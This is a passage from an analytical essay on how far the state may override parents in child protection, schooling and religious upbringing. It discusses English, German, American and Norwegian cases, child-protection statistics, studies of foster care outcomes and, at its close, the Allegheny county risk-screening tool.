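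Some of this is easy to defend, because school staff see a child every day and may notice bruises. Sara Sharif, a ten-year-old whose father and stepmother murdered her in 2023, had left school a few months earlier, supposedly to be taught at home. Keeping a child at school during an enquiry is also a far smaller step than taking her into care. The only similar defence of the rule for special schools is that their pupils may be more vulnerable and harder to teach at home. The Together Trust, a charity, warns in its analysis *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* that assuming school is always in a child's best interests risks oversimplifying, and that the requirements may feel punitive to families whose children are too distressed to attend.

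The Act also provides for a pilot in which any parent who wants to move a child from school to home education must first meet the council. The pilot can cover up to 30% of councils and must run for at least two years, after which ministers can extend the requirement nationwide by regulations. The child must normally attend the meeting. Douglas might have approved of the child's attendance, but the list of topics for discussion includes the parents' reasons and the child's support needs and does not expressly include the child's wishes.

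In April the Department for Education (2026) told parents that these measures were not yet in force and that it would consult on guidance and regulations first.

The stated test alone shows little about how readily a state will intervene, as England and Germany illustrate. German courts must find that a child is in danger, a stricter requirement on paper than an English council's best interests test. But Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2007 that persistently refusing to send children to school itself endangers them, so the danger test covers every determined home educator. England applies its looser test to a small number of families and has no equivalent rule for the rest.

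### Storybooks in Maryland

In the US Supreme Court case *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), parents objected to particular lessons rather than to school. The school board in Montgomery County, Maryland, had added five storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its English lessons for children from kindergarten to fifth grade. In one, a girl worries that her favourite uncle will have less time for her after he marries another man. The board at first let parents take their children out of these lessons, but ended this in 2023 because the many requests were disrupting classes. Muslim and Christian parents sued.

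The Court ruled for the parents by six votes to three. Their case had not yet gone to trial, so the Court issued a temporary order requiring the board to notify them before using the books and to excuse their children. Justice Alito, quoting Yoder, held for the majority that the government burdens parents' religious exercise when it requires their children to receive teaching that poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they want to pass on. He thought the books presented same-sex marriage as something to celebrate, to children too young to question that message. He also relied on the board's advice to teachers, which included a suggestion that if a child said someone born a girl cannot be a boy, the teacher should tell the child the comment was "hurtful".

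American courts usually let a general rule stand even if it makes some people's religious practice harder. Alito held that a burden like the one in Yoder is an exception, so the board had to show that its policy served an interest of the highest order and was narrowly designed to serve it. The board could not show this, partly because it still allowed opt-outs for other reasons. Burger had remarked that few groups could match the Amish, but Alito confined that remark to parents who want to withdraw a child from all conventional schooling.

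Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the books only exposed children to the fact that gay people exist and have families who love them. She quoted other advice from the board telling teachers to acknowledge a child's religious belief and explain that people can respect each other without agreeing. No teacher had asked a child to renounce anything. In her view, Yoder was about a law that compelled parents to do what their religion forbade, and the Court had said so in 1988, when it refused to make the limits of government action depend on "measuring the effects" on a believer's spiritual development. She also warned that the new test had no limit. Parents had already gone to court over lessons on evolution, stories about wizards and accounts of women with careers.

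Sotomayor is right that the test is very broad, but an opt-out does less harm than her examples imply. The school can still teach the lesson to everyone else, and five books are a small part of a child's education. Shelley Burtt, a political theorist, argued in *Religious Parents, Secular Schools* (1994) that schools should accommodate objections like these because a religious upbringing can also teach a child to reason and make moral choices. The harm grows if many families opt out of many things, or if schools avoid trouble by dropping the material altogether, as Sotomayor feared.

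The Supreme Court has already relied on the ruling in a case that had nothing to do with storybooks, when it reopened the dispute over New York's vaccine rules. This extends the ruling considerably, since vaccination involves no teaching.

Little in either opinion concerns what the children wanted. Alito asked whether the lessons would interfere with the religious development their parents had planned, whereas Feinberg would have asked whether missing the lessons would leave the children less able to choose for themselves. A child who hears at home that same-sex marriage is wrong, and at school that it is a cause for celebration, at least knows that people disagree. This is a reason to prefer mixed classrooms, but it does not show that missing one of the lessons harms a child.

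### Measuring a lost option

The alleged harm in these disputes was that the child would grow up with fewer choices, or with a narrower idea of what the choices were, not that the child had been injured. A threshold for physical harm works because a judge can compare a broken arm with a healthy one, but there is no obvious way to compare an Amish farmer with the engineer he might have become, particularly if he is happy.

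In the scoring example from the care cases, a judge intervenes if gravity multiplied by probability reaches 5. Suppose the same rule applies to Amish schooling, one child in five leaves the community, and missing two years of school does each leaver 20 points of harm out of 100. The expected harm is 4, so the parents keep their discretion. But Feinberg would say that the children who stay have also lost something, because they never had a real choice. If that loss is 2 points for each of them, the total becomes 5.6 and the state may intervene. The decision depends on whether an option has value to someone who never misses it, which no evidence about the children could settle.

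Diekema's conditions would nearly always favour the parents in these cases, because the loss would come years later and is rarely serious by medical standards. Yet most people accept compulsory education. States have mostly avoided the problem by setting a minimum for everyone, as Mill proposed, instead of proving harm to each child. Yoder and Mahmoud both concerned exemptions from a general rule. Setting a general minimum works quite well while the minimum is modest, but Germany's experience suggests that it works less well when the state also cares about what kind of person the school produces.

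A superintelligent guardian might be able to estimate, for each child, how likely she was to leave and what she would then wish she had learned. If it treated every lost option as harm, it would find harm in every home, for the reason Mills gives. But it might also make many of these losses reversible. Better teaching could therefore increase parents' discretion, although better medicine tends to reduce it. If a woman who left the Amish at 25 could quickly get an excellent free education, there would be much less reason to overrule her parents when she was 14. She would still have to want that education, though, and her upbringing could affect whether she did.

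## Religious upbringing: the Twelve Tribes and a Hasidic family

In 2012 and 2013, Bavarian officials also raised schooling, among other subjects, with the Twelve Tribes, a small church whose members lived communally. But the state took the community's children away because adults there beat them with rods.

### Caning in the Twelve Tribes

About 100 members of the Twelve Tribes lived at Klosterzimmern and about 20 more in nearby Wörnitz, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Wetjen and Others v. Germany* (2018). In August 2013 a television reporter gave the authorities hidden-camera footage of ten canings of children aged three to twelve. The reporter said the adult doing the caning was usually not the child's parent. Six former members then told a family court that adults swaddled babies tightly to suppress their urge to move, and caned children from about age three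 to about twelve. They also said the community pressed parents to conform.

The court withdrew the parents' rights to decide where their children lived and to make health and schooling decisions for them. The order covered every child at Klosterzimmern, and another court made a similar order for Wörnitz. On 5 September about 100 police officers helped the youth office collect the children from Klosterzimmern and seized seven wooden rods. Examinations found no physical signs of abuse on the children whose parents later complained to the European Court of Human Rights.

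The first orders rested on evidence about the community as a whole. None of the families in *Wetjen* appeared in the footage, and the court had not yet heard them. In England's Re J, a possibility that a mother had hurt a child could not support a care order. The German judges had stronger evidence, because witnesses and film had established the practice and the parents later defended it. The Wetjens would not say whether they had caned their two-year-old son, but they quoted Bible passages that they thought justified caning. The European Court of Human Rights' *Tlapak and Others v. Germany* (2018) records that the Pingens, in Wörnitz, confirmed they had used a rod on their two daughters, who said it happened every day. A psychologist thought it almost certain that another couple, the Tlapaks, would cane their small son if he stayed with them.

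The different treatment of the three Schott sisters, who had the same parents and religion, is the best evidence that the courts were acting on the practice of caning and not on belief. The eldest, who was 14, said that the caning had stopped after her bat mitzvah, a coming-of-age ceremony, so the court sent her home to the community. Her younger sisters also wanted to go back, but adults there still caned children of their age, so the court kept them in care.

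In March 2018 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in both cases that withdrawing the parents' authority had not violated their right to family life. The court said parents may promote their religious convictions to their children, even "in an insistent and overbearing manner", as long as they do not expose the children to dangerous practices or to physical or psychological harm. The parents had complained that German courts were punishing them for their church membership, and the court replied that the parents themselves had connected caning with religion.

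### Whether anything milder would have worked

German law allows the state to separate a child from her parents only if no other measure can avert the danger. The courts rejected unannounced visits because the marks of a caning fade quickly, while its psychological effects take a long time to show. They thought parenting classes would fail because the parents' faith required them to use the rod. Even a sincere promise from the parents not to cane their children would not have been enough at Klosterzimmern, because other adults there also looked after the children and might have caned them.

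The Tlapaks and the Pingens eventually said that they would stop caning their children. The judges thought they said this to get their children back. That inference was reasonable, since the parents had defended caning throughout the proceedings, but it left them with little they could say that would help their case.

In September 2014 the Ansbach family court tried to broker agreements for the children's return. The talks broke down partly because the parents would not accept state schooling and therapy for the children. State schooling could help protect the children, since a teacher might notice a frightened child. But the court wanted it to secure their "autonomous development" as well as to prevent caning. The children had been removed because of caning, but the conditions for their return reached further into the family's way of life. The Pingens later offered two months of supervised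 reunification, after which the family would move to the Czech Republic. The youth office had better reasons to refuse that offer, because the supervision would have ended at the border.

The courts did less to measure the harm of separation. The Wetjens' son was still breastfeeding, and when his mother refused to wean him, the authorities took him from her by force. The parents argued that removal hurt their children more than caning did. The European Court of Human Rights called splitting up a family a very serious interference, but it did not compare the two harms. It relied on the risk of inhuman or degrading punishment, which the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits absolutely. Six months after the children's removal, the Munich appeal court had acknowledged that only a pending expert report could establish how such an upbringing affected them.

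An absolute rule like this is easier to apply consistently than a judgement about harm, because a court needs to establish only that adults are caning children. But it can also justify removing children when removal makes things worse, so it is even more important to consider milder measures. Germany admitted that it had violated the rights of the two families in *Wetjen* by leaving the interim order in force too long, and paid them €9,000 and €8,000.

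### A Hasidic family disagrees about schools

*Re G* was a dispute over schooling, and nobody had hit the children. The parents' families had belonged to the Hasidic, or Chareidi, community of ultra-Orthodox Jews for generations, according to *Re G (Children)* (2012), a summary by the barristers' chambers 4PB. After the parents separated, the mother left the community but still considered herself an Orthodox Jew. She wanted the five children, aged three to 11, to attend a co-educational Orthodox school, while the father wanted single-sex ultra-Orthodox schools, as Solicitors Journal's *Judge children's welfare 'by standards of 2012'* reports. A family judge chose the mother's school, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the father's appeal in October 2012.

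Because this was a dispute between parents, the welfare test applied without any threshold, and a judge could reject the father's choice without finding it harmful. Lord Justice Munby, who gave the leading judgment, saw the case as a contest between the mother's arguments about education and the father's arguments about a way of life. He thought a judge in this position should act as a "judicial reasonable parent" by the standards of 2012.

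The Court of Appeal's *In the matter of M (Children)* (2017) quotes Munby's account of what such a parent would want: equality of opportunity between communities and between boys and girls, encouragement of aspiration, including the child's own, and children who reach adulthood "best equipped both to decide what kind of life they want to lead" and to pursue it. A judge should therefore be cautious about approving an upbringing that might close off those decisions. This makes something very like Feinberg's right to an open future part of the welfare test. The UK Human Rights Blog's *In the name of God* (2012) reports that Munby rejected the father's complaint that the family judge had given too much weight to secular education and careers, and agreed that the mother's schools offered a more rounded education.

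Munby also said that courts take an "essentially neutral view of religious beliefs" and do not weigh one religion against another. He was neutral about theology, but his three aims favour some religious lives over others. A father who thinks that boys and girls should learn apart, and that a good life lies within one community, loses because of values he may not share. In an earlier case, Lord Justice Scarman had warned that courts might exaggerate the risks of raising children as Jehovah's Witnesses because the group was unpopular. He said that a narrower and stricter life than most people's was not necessarily contrary to a child's welfare.

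In Munby's favour, he did not have to find that the father's schools were bad, and the children would remain Orthodox Jews either way. But he asked which upbringing would leave them with more opportunities, and the stricter parent will usually start at a disadvantage on that test.

### When a community threatens to exclude the children

The welfare test was harder to apply in *J v B*. A father in North Manchester's Charedi community left home in June 2015 to live as a woman. The judges call her the children's father and refer to her as "she". The five children stayed with their mother, and both parents still wanted them to grow up in the community. But when the father asked to see them, witnesses from the community said that other families would shun the children if they saw her.

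Mr Justice Peter Jackson identified fifteen arguments for allowing the children to meet their father, and found that they would suffer serious harm without that relationship. He also found that they would suffer serious harm if the community excluded them. He had begun the hearing inclined to believe that the community would tolerate contact, and he pointed out that nobody had given him an example of ostracism. A foster carer then described two. One involved a 15-year-old girl whom someone in the community had sexually abused. She lost all her childhood friends after she went into foster care, because a friend's mother did not want her own daughter to hear about "things".

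Rabbi Ariel Abel, who grew up in the community, disagreed with witnesses who thought exclusion was inevitable. He argued that Jewish law requires children to honour even a sinful parent, and he thought the community would step back if both parents made proper arrangements. Jackson admired this view but doubted that the community would act on it. In January 2017 he refused face-to-face contact and ordered indirect contact, such as letters, four times a year. Another rabbi had told him that indirect contact would not lead to ostracism, because it would not give the children "a living relationship" with their father.

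The Court of Appeal allowed the father's appeal that December. It observed that, on Jackson's reasoning, the more unwilling the adults around a child are to compromise, the less a court can do for her. In non-religious cases where one parent turns a child against the other, judges may move the child to live with the rejected parent, or start a process that could lead to the child being taken into care. The appeal judges thought Jackson should have confronted the mother and the community with such possibilities, and should have tried contact before giving up on it. They added that a school would break equality law if it ostracised a pupil because of her father's transgender status, and that a court should not simply count such unlawful behaviour as a reason against contact.

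The appeal judges were right that giving way to a threat rewards it. If the prospect of exclusion is enough to stop a parent from seeing her children, any close-knit group can get the same result by being harsh enough. But if the court had stood firm, five children who had threatened nobody would have borne the consequences. Equality law could restrain their schools but could not make other families invite them home. Jackson was trying to protect these children from a reaction he could not change, while the appeal judges doubted that he had tried hard enough to change it.

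Events did not fully support either approach. CRIN's *J v B*, a case summary by a children's rights organisation, cites a newspaper report that teachers had told pupils to stop talking to one of the children, a few weeks after Jackson refused direct contact. If the report was accurate, his concession did not protect that child. The appeal did not reunite the family either. By January 2020, according to *A (Children)*, a digest of the final ruling, the father had accepted "with great reluctance" that the children opposed contact, and she abandoned her claim.

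A superintelligent guardian would face the same problem if it always chose what was best for each child and took everyone else's behaviour as given. Predicting cruelty more accurately would only give it a stronger reason to yield. It could refuse on principle to yield to such threats, but some children would then suffer for the sake of others.

### The difference that parents' agreement makes

If the parents in *Re G* had stayed together and chosen the father's schools, the children would have had the same interest in a broad education, but no judge would have compared those schools with the mother's. A local authority seeking a care order would have had to prove significant harm under section 31, and nothing in the reported facts suggests that it could have.

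Part of this difference is justified. The usual presumption in favour of parents cannot settle a dispute between two fit parents who want incompatible things, and a court that refused to decide would favour whichever parent had already enrolled the children. Victorian judges often followed the father's wishes. In the 1883 case of *Agar-Ellis*, the Court of Appeal let a man impose hardship on his 17-year-old daughter in the name of his faith, a decision that a later Law Lord called "dreadful". Deciding by the child's welfare is plainly better than following the father.

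A judge who chooses between two parents' proposals also does less damage if he is wrong, because at least one loving parent supports his order. When the state overrules parents who agree, neither parent supports the result, and the child may have to live with their resentment. This justifies a higher threshold for interfering with a united family. The threshold has to rest on the harm and risk of intervening, because a child of united parents may lose just as much from a narrow schooling.

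The two kinds of case also overlap. Jackson gave weight to the fact that both parents still wanted the children to grow up in the community. The Court of Appeal said that the parents' agreement could not release a court from its own duty to respect human rights, and that a judge is not confined to the issues the parents raise. A dispute about whether a father could see her children thus led appeal judges to mention taking them into public care, although a care order would still have required proof of significant harm. Agreement between parents keeps most families out of court, but it protects them less once one parent has brought a case.

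The political philosopher Matthew Clayton would not give parents' agreement this importance. In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), he compares parents' power over a child with the state's power over its citizens. A child does not choose her parents, they can compel her to obey, and their decisions profoundly affect her life. Liberals who follow John Rawls think a state should use its power only on principles citizens of different faiths could reasonably accept, so it should not establish a church. Clayton applies the same limit to parents. They should teach a child to treat other people justly, but should not enrol her in a religion, for example by baptising her, or raise her as an atheist.

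Feinberg objected to an upbringing that left a child unable to choose another life. Clayton also objects when a child could easily leave her religion as an adult, because someone else has still committed her to aims she did not choose. On his view, neither parent in *Re G* had a right to give the children an Orthodox upbringing, and agreement between the parents would not have counted as the children's consent.

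One reply is that the comparison with the state fails because a state that imposes a religion on adults overrides convictions they already hold, and a three-year-old has none. A defender of Clayton can answer that the child will have convictions one day and may resent what others did before then. But she may equally resent having grown up outside her parents' faith, and her parents cannot ask her in advance.

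Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift reply differently in *Family Values* (2014). They think family life is valuable largely because of the intimacy between parents and children, which would suffer if parents had to hide what matters most to them. A parent may therefore take a child to church as part of sharing a life with her. But Brighouse and Swift do not give parents a general right to shape their children's beliefs, so this defence covers an ordinary religious home better than a deliberate effort to shut out every alternative.

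Clayton argues persuasively that two parents' agreement is not the child's agreement. Justifying a role for the state is much harder, because it could hardly stop parents from passing on a religion without monitoring them at home and, in stubborn cases, taking their children away. The Twelve Tribes case shows how much removal can harm a family, even when the practice is as serious as caning.

English judges see few religious disputes between parents, because going to court is expensive and miserable. A superintelligent guardian that any parent could consult for free might be asked to settle disputes about bedtime prayers as well as schools. If it decided each dispute as Munby did, the parent whose wishes were closer to its idea of a reasonable upbringing would usually win. The other parent would learn to expect this and might give way without anyone consulting the guardian. The guardian could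 then change the upbringing of many children without ever overruling parents who agreed.

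## How far child protection has spread: England, the United States and Norway

Few of the families that child-protection services investigate ever go before a judge, so reported court cases are a poor guide to whether thresholds have limited the state's power. Official statistics are more useful, provided they separate investigations, court orders and removals of children, which have grown at very different rates.

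### England: more investigations than removals

English councils make enquiries under section 47 of the Children Act 1989 when they reasonably suspect significant harm to a child. If the enquiries confirm a continuing risk, professionals hold a conference and may put the child on a protection plan. None of these steps needs a judge's approval.

The Department for Education's *Children in need* (2025) counts 230,590 such enquiries in the year to March 2025, the most since the series began in 2013. Some children had more than one. Family Rights Group's *Record number of families dragged into child protection system* (2025), from a charity that advises parents, puts the number of children at 195,250. Combining the department's figures with the charity's count gives this picture:

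| Year to March | 2013 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals to children's services | 593,470 | 632,830 | +7% |
| Children under section 47 enquiry | 117,350 | 195,250 | +66% |
| Children on protection plans at year end | 43,190 | 49,420 | +14% |
| Children entering care | 28,970 | 32,310 | +12% |
| Children in care at year end | 68,060 | 81,720 | +20% |

The charity estimates that 85,120 children went through an enquiry in 2024/25 that did not find significant harm, almost four times as many as in 2012/13. It subtracts the number of children who were on a plan at any time that year from the number under enquiry. This method is rough because some children on plans had their enquiry in an earlier year, and some children go into care without ever having a plan. The department's own ratio of conferences to enquiries is more reliable, and it fell from 47% in 2013 to 31% in 2025.

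The purpose of an enquiry is to find out whether a suspicion is right, so one that leads to no further action is not necessarily a mistake. But enquiries frighten parents, who know their children could be removed, and councils now investigate many more families for each child they go on to protect.

Between 2020 and 2025 enquiries rose by 14.7% while referrals fell by 1.6%, so more reporting does not explain the recent growth in enquiries. Councils may now send milder cases to other services before they count as referrals, which would make the remaining referrals more serious. However, this is hard to reconcile with the fact that social workers assessed 30.8% of referrals in 2025 as involving a child who was not in need, the highest share in the series.

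Care figures have changed less, and the trend depends heavily on the starting year. The Department for Education's *Children looked after in England including adoptions* (2026) records 82,910 children in care on 31 March 2026, or 69 in every 10,000, which is 74% more than in 1994. But 33,790 children entered care in the latest year, only 7% more than in 1995. Dividing the number in care by the number of entries gives a rough average stay of a year and a half in 1995 and two and a half years in 2026. So England has more children in care than in the mid-1990s mainly because they stay longer.

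The increase is 45% if measured from 2008, when entries were at their lowest. That November, there was a public outcry after a trial over the death of Peter Connelly, a toddler in north London whom social workers and doctors had seen many times. Entries rose from 23,250 in the year to March 2008 to 28,090 in the year to March 2010, although Parliament had not changed the threshold. Neefjes notes that the number of children under section 31 orders more than doubled between 2007 and 2017, and warns that the threshold is only one of many possible influences. The number of children in care rose by only 21% in those years, so her figure is probably for new orders each year, not children in care on a given day.

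Many children enter care without a court applying the threshold. In 2026, 56% of new entrants came in under a voluntary agreement, which does not require proof of significant harm. Even if all 6,870 unaccompanied asylum-seeking children among the entrants came in this way, about 12,000 other children did too. Parents can have good reasons to agree, such as illness, but some agree because they expect the council to go to court if they refuse. A court order does not always separate a family, since about 6% of children in care were living with their parents.

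Judges have restricted adoption from care. Adoptions rose from 3,090 in 2011 to 5,360 in 2015 and have since fallen to 2,720. The department links the fall to two rulings in 2013 that allowed adoption only when there was no alternative. The two-year delay is plausible because a child now spends an average of 27 months in care before adoption. The number of children in care kept rising, though, so the rulings made the most permanent step rarer without reducing the state's overall involvement.

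### What counts as harm

The Children Act 1989 expanded the state's power to intervene in one way and restricted it in another. It let courts act on likely future harm, whereas the main earlier statute had concentrated on harm that had already begun. It also stopped councils from using the High Court's wardship powers to put a child in care solely because care was in the child's best interests.

The Adoption and Children Act 2002 later added the words about a child seeing or hearing someone ill-treat another person, which took effect in 2005. They gave social workers a clear statutory basis for treating violence between adults as a child-protection matter. The change in wording was small, because emotional damage already counted as harm. The Domestic Abuse Act 2021 went further and recognised children who see, hear or experience the effects of abuse as victims themselves. In 2025 social workers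 recorded that a parent was a victim of domestic abuse in around a third of the cases for which they listed the factors involved.

Most people would probably welcome this widening, since living with violence can damage a child badly. But it can also count against the parent who was hit. If a mother stays with a violent man, a court may decide that she is failing to protect her child, and the threshold does not depend on whether she is to blame.

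New York's highest court dealt with this problem in *Nicholson v. Scoppetta* (2004). City officials had removed children from mothers who had been beaten by their partners. The court held that a child's exposure to domestic violence did not by itself show that the mother had neglected the child. It also told judges to weigh the risk at home against the harm of removal, a comparison largely missing from the Twelve Tribes rulings.

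American definitions of child abuse had been widening since the 1960s, when states began requiring doctors to report injuries that suggested abuse. A federal law of 1974 encouraged states to include neglect, sexual abuse and mental injury. Officials now classify about three in four confirmed victims as neglected, and fewer than one in five as physically abused. Neglect is harder to identify than physical abuse, because an empty fridge or an unsupervised child may be a sign of poverty rather than neglect.

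Some states have since narrowed their laws. In 2018 Utah became the first to provide that letting a sufficiently mature child walk to school or play outside alone is not neglect, as long as the child's basic needs are met. Texas, Oklahoma, Colorado, Virginia and others later passed similar "childhood independence" laws. Texas also rewrote its general definition of neglect in 2021, so officials must now show "blatant disregard" for the consequences of an act or omission, and either actual harm or "immediate danger" to the child's physical health or safety. An English court requires only a real possibility of significant harm, which need not be physical or immediate.

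Less than six months after the Texas law made it harder to accuse parents of neglect, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's child-protection agency to investigate parents whose children were receiving medical treatment for gender transition. He was trying to extend the meaning of abuse without changing the statute, and he relied on an opinion from the attorney general that some of these treatments could be child abuse under existing law. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in May 2022 that neither man had the power to direct the agency's investigations.

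### The United States: one child in three

Hyunil Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Lifetime Prevalence of Investigating Child Maltreatment Among US Children*, estimated that 37% of American children experience a child-protection investigation by the age of 18. The figure was 53% for Black children, 32% for Hispanic children, 28% for white children and 10% for Asian and Pacific Islander children.

The researchers used national records from 2003 to 2014 to estimate, for each year of age, the chance that a child with no previous investigation would have a first one. They then combined those chances as if one child had lived through all of them, rather than following a group of children from birth. A small yearly risk can produce a much larger lifetime figure. With a hypothetical constant risk of 2.5% a year, about 63% of children (0.975^18) would reach 18 without an investigation, and the other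 37% would have had at least one.

The method assumes that the rates in those years would hold throughout a childhood. It also depends on recognising first investigations, and a child who moves to another state may look like a new case, which would raise the estimate. But Frank Edwards and colleagues (2021) also found high rates when they applied the same approach to the 20 most populous American counties. The median lifetime risk of investigation was 41%, and for Black children the risk ranged from 43% to 72% across the counties.

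Far fewer children go through the later stages. Other studies using this life-table method estimate that about one American child in eight has a confirmed case of maltreatment by 18, about 6% enter foster care, and about 1% have a parent whose rights a court ends. These estimates cover slightly different years, but the gap between 37% and 6% is too wide for that to matter much. The foster care estimate for Black children was about 11%.

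Federal figures for 2023 show the same pattern in a single year. State agencies investigated or assessed about 3.1 million children, roughly 4% of all children, and confirmed maltreatment of about 546,000. About 175,000 entered foster care. On 30 September 2023, 343,000 children were in foster care, about 47 in every 10,000, which was a lower rate than in England. The number in foster care had peaked at 567,000 in 1999.

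The American 4% is not directly comparable with the 1.6% or so of English children under section 47 enquiry in a year, because the American total includes assessments of less serious reports. English social workers also complete almost 650,000 general assessments a year. The countries may differ more in what they call an investigation than in how many families they examine. Removal statistics are incomplete too. Josh Gupta-Kagan, an American law professor, has described a "hidden foster care system" in which agencies persuade parents to send a child to relatives by threatening formal removal. Those children usually do not appear in the foster care count.

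The racial gap could reflect differences in poverty and actual danger, or officials treating similar families differently. Jason Baron and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these explanations using more than 200,000 allegations in Michigan, which were assigned almost at random to hotline staff and investigators. Black children were 55% more likely to enter foster care than white children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. The difference was concentrated among children who did have that potential, so part of the problem may be that officials leave white children in danger too often.

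### Norway: when the child's interests leave out the family

Norway's child welfare law also required serious deficiencies in a child's care, or something similarly grave, before the authorities could take the child into care against the parents' wishes. The child's best interests then carried decisive weight. About 50,000 children a year receive some help from the child welfare service, most of them while living at home.

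*Strand Lobben and Others v. Norway* (2019) concerned what happened after a removal. Trude Strand Lobben agreed to stay at a family centre with her newborn son in 2008. Staff became worried about his weight and her ability to look after him. When she decided to leave with him after about three weeks, the authorities placed him in emergency foster care. A court later limited her contact to four two-hour visits a year. By the time the authorities let his foster parents adopt him, she had married and had another child, who was living with her.

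In 2017 a smaller panel of the European Court of Human Rights had found no violation by four votes to three. The Grand Chamber disagreed by 13 votes to four. It accepted that a child's best interests are paramount, but held that the Norwegian authorities had focused on the boy's interests without genuinely trying to balance them against his family's. They had also relied on old expert reports, although his supposed vulnerability was a main reason for the adoption. Eight hours of contact a year gave them very little evidence of how mother and son could get on.

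This ruling shows a weakness in any test that applies the threshold once and then asks what is best for the child. Moving a child who has settled with foster parents may hurt him, as with Amelia in Re B, whether or not the original removal was right. If the state also keeps visits rare, it helps to create the distance from his parents that later justifies adoption. The Grand Chamber requires the state to keep working towards reuniting the family unless that would harm the child. Critics can fairly reply that this makes a child wait for parents to improve, and some never do.

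The court found against Norway in a series of further cases. In *Abdi Ibrahim v. Norway* (2021), the son of a Muslim refugee from Somalia had been placed with Christian foster parents. She did not ask for his return, but she opposed his adoption and wanted him to keep his cultural and religious roots. The Grand Chamber unanimously found a violation of her right to family life, which it interpreted in light of religious freedom. Norway's Supreme Court had already responded in March 2020 with three judgments that stressed reunion, more generous contact and better evidence, while still allowing adoption in exceptional cases. Norwegian courts at several levels had approved the original decisions, and the correction came from outside the country.

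### Whether removal helped the children

Comparing children in care with children at home cannot show whether care helps, because the children officials remove have usually had worse lives already. Economists instead rely on the fact that agencies in many places assign cases to investigators by rotation. Some investigators remove children more readily than others, and rotation makes it largely a matter of chance whether a family gets a strict or a lenient one.

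Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict investigators remove five children in every 100, lenient ones remove two, and the two groups of families are otherwise alike. If the strict group later has 0.6 more arrests per 100 children, the three additional removals must account for the difference, so removal raised those children's chance of arrest by 20 percentage points. The result applies only to children at the margin, whom one investigator would remove and another would leave at home, and not to children whom every investigator would remove.

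*Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (Doyle, 2007) applied this method to more than 15,000 school-age children in Illinois. Children at the margin tended to do better if they stayed at home, especially older children. Press reports of the study gave arrest rates of 14% for those who stayed at home and 44% for those who went into foster care, and teenage motherhood rates of 33% and 56%. The estimates were imprecise, and Doyle urged caution about their size. In a 2008 follow-up, he found that foster care made children at the margin two to three times more likely to enter the criminal justice system as adults.

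Max Gross and Jason Baron (2022) found the opposite in *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, a study of Michigan schoolchildren from 2008 onwards. Foster care roughly halved the chance of a later maltreatment allegation, a drop of about 13 percentage points. It raised school attendance by about 6% and mathematics scores by about a third of a standard deviation, a large effect for an intervention in education. The gains appeared mostly after the children had left care, when most were back with their parents. Gross and Baron think improvements made by the parents are an important part of the explanation. They later found that foster care also reduced adult crime.

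Differences between the two states could explain both results. The Michigan placements were fairly short and most children returned to their families, while Illinois in the 1990s was known for long stays. Foster care also changed over the two decades that separate much of the data. Anthony Bald and colleagues (2022) found in Rhode Island that removal before the age of six improved girls' test scores and made them less likely to repeat a grade, but had no detectable effect on boys. Together these studies suggest that the effect of foster care depends on the child's age and on what the state does after removal, so they should not be averaged into a single verdict.

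A finding that removal helps would not settle where the threshold should lie, either. For Hedley and Lady Hale, a gain like a higher mathematics score could not justify taking a child. The fall in maltreatment allegations is different because it concerns the harm the threshold exists to prevent.

These studies also cannot show whether an investigation helps when the child stays at home, which is the most common outcome. Kristine Campbell and colleagues (2010) compared investigated families with similar families who had not been investigated. They found no noticeable difference in poverty, family functioning or children's behaviour, but mothers in the investigated families had more symptoms of depression. This evidence is weaker than that from Illinois and Michigan because the investigated families were not chosen at random. Still, it gives little reason to assume that an investigation helps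 just because it is thorough.

### Growing need, better detection or a lower bar

Rising numbers could mean that more children need protection. Davara Bennett and colleagues (2022) compared English local authorities over time and linked rising child poverty to about 10,000 additional entries into care between 2015 and 2020, or 8% of the total for children under 16. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2025* (2025) links gaps in other services, above all mental health care, to a growing number of children with complex needs. According to the Institute for Government's *Fixing the children's social care market*, unaccompanied asylum-seeking children do not explain most of the growth in the care rate.

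Officials may also be finding harm that their predecessors missed or tolerated. In the 1960s few people outside medicine discussed child abuse, and police called to a violent home might have ignored a child listening upstairs. If the state now acts in such cases, its reach has grown, but it could still be applying the same principle with better information.

Local differences are harder to explain by need alone. In 2026, 192 of every 10,000 children in Blackpool were in care, compared with 27 in Harrow. Blackpool is much poorer, so some gap is expected. But between 2022 and 2026 the rate rose from 125 to 162 in Redcar and Cleveland and fell from 186 to 126 in North East Lincolnshire. Both places are under the same statute, and family life probably did not change that much in opposite directions in four years, so local practice seems the more likely cause.

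The evidence of drift is strongest for investigation. The proportion of English enquiries leading to a conference fell by a third, when it should have stayed roughly level if officials had been applying an unchanged standard to a growing problem. The evidence is weaker for removal. English entries into care are close to their 1995 level, American foster care has shrunk by about 40% since 1999, and English adoptions have halved since 2015. Court oversight may account for some of this difference, since judges examine contested removals but hardly ever examine a decision to investigate. Cost may be another reason, since an enquiry costs a council far less than years of foster care.

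English ministers now say they want to shift the balance from enforcement towards help. The children's minister, MacAlister (2026), said in *National Children and Adult Services Conference* that the system had too often seen families as the problem, and described a large expansion of family group decision-making, in which relatives help to plan a child's care. It is too early to know whether this will reduce investigations or add another service alongside them.

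A fall in numbers is as hard to interpret as a rise. Removals in Texas had been falling for several years before the 2021 change, and they dropped sharply after it. The state may have left more adequate families alone, or it may have left more children in danger, and a count of removals can't distinguish between the two. A study like Doyle's could help, but only after the children had grown up.

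## Software in the process: a county's risk score and chatbots that alert parents

Some American agencies have brought in software to help decide whether to investigate a family, a decision that judges hardly ever examine. The best-known example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports about children to follow up.

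### From a phone call to a score

Most cases begin when somebody such as a teacher, a doctor, a police officer or a relative reports a concern. State officials first sort the reports by type. If the caller alleges abuse as Pennsylvania law defines it, the county has to investigate. The other reports mostly allege neglect, and the county can choose which of them to look into. The tool affects only that choice, but it covers about 85% of the reports studied by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan belonged to the team that designed the tool.)

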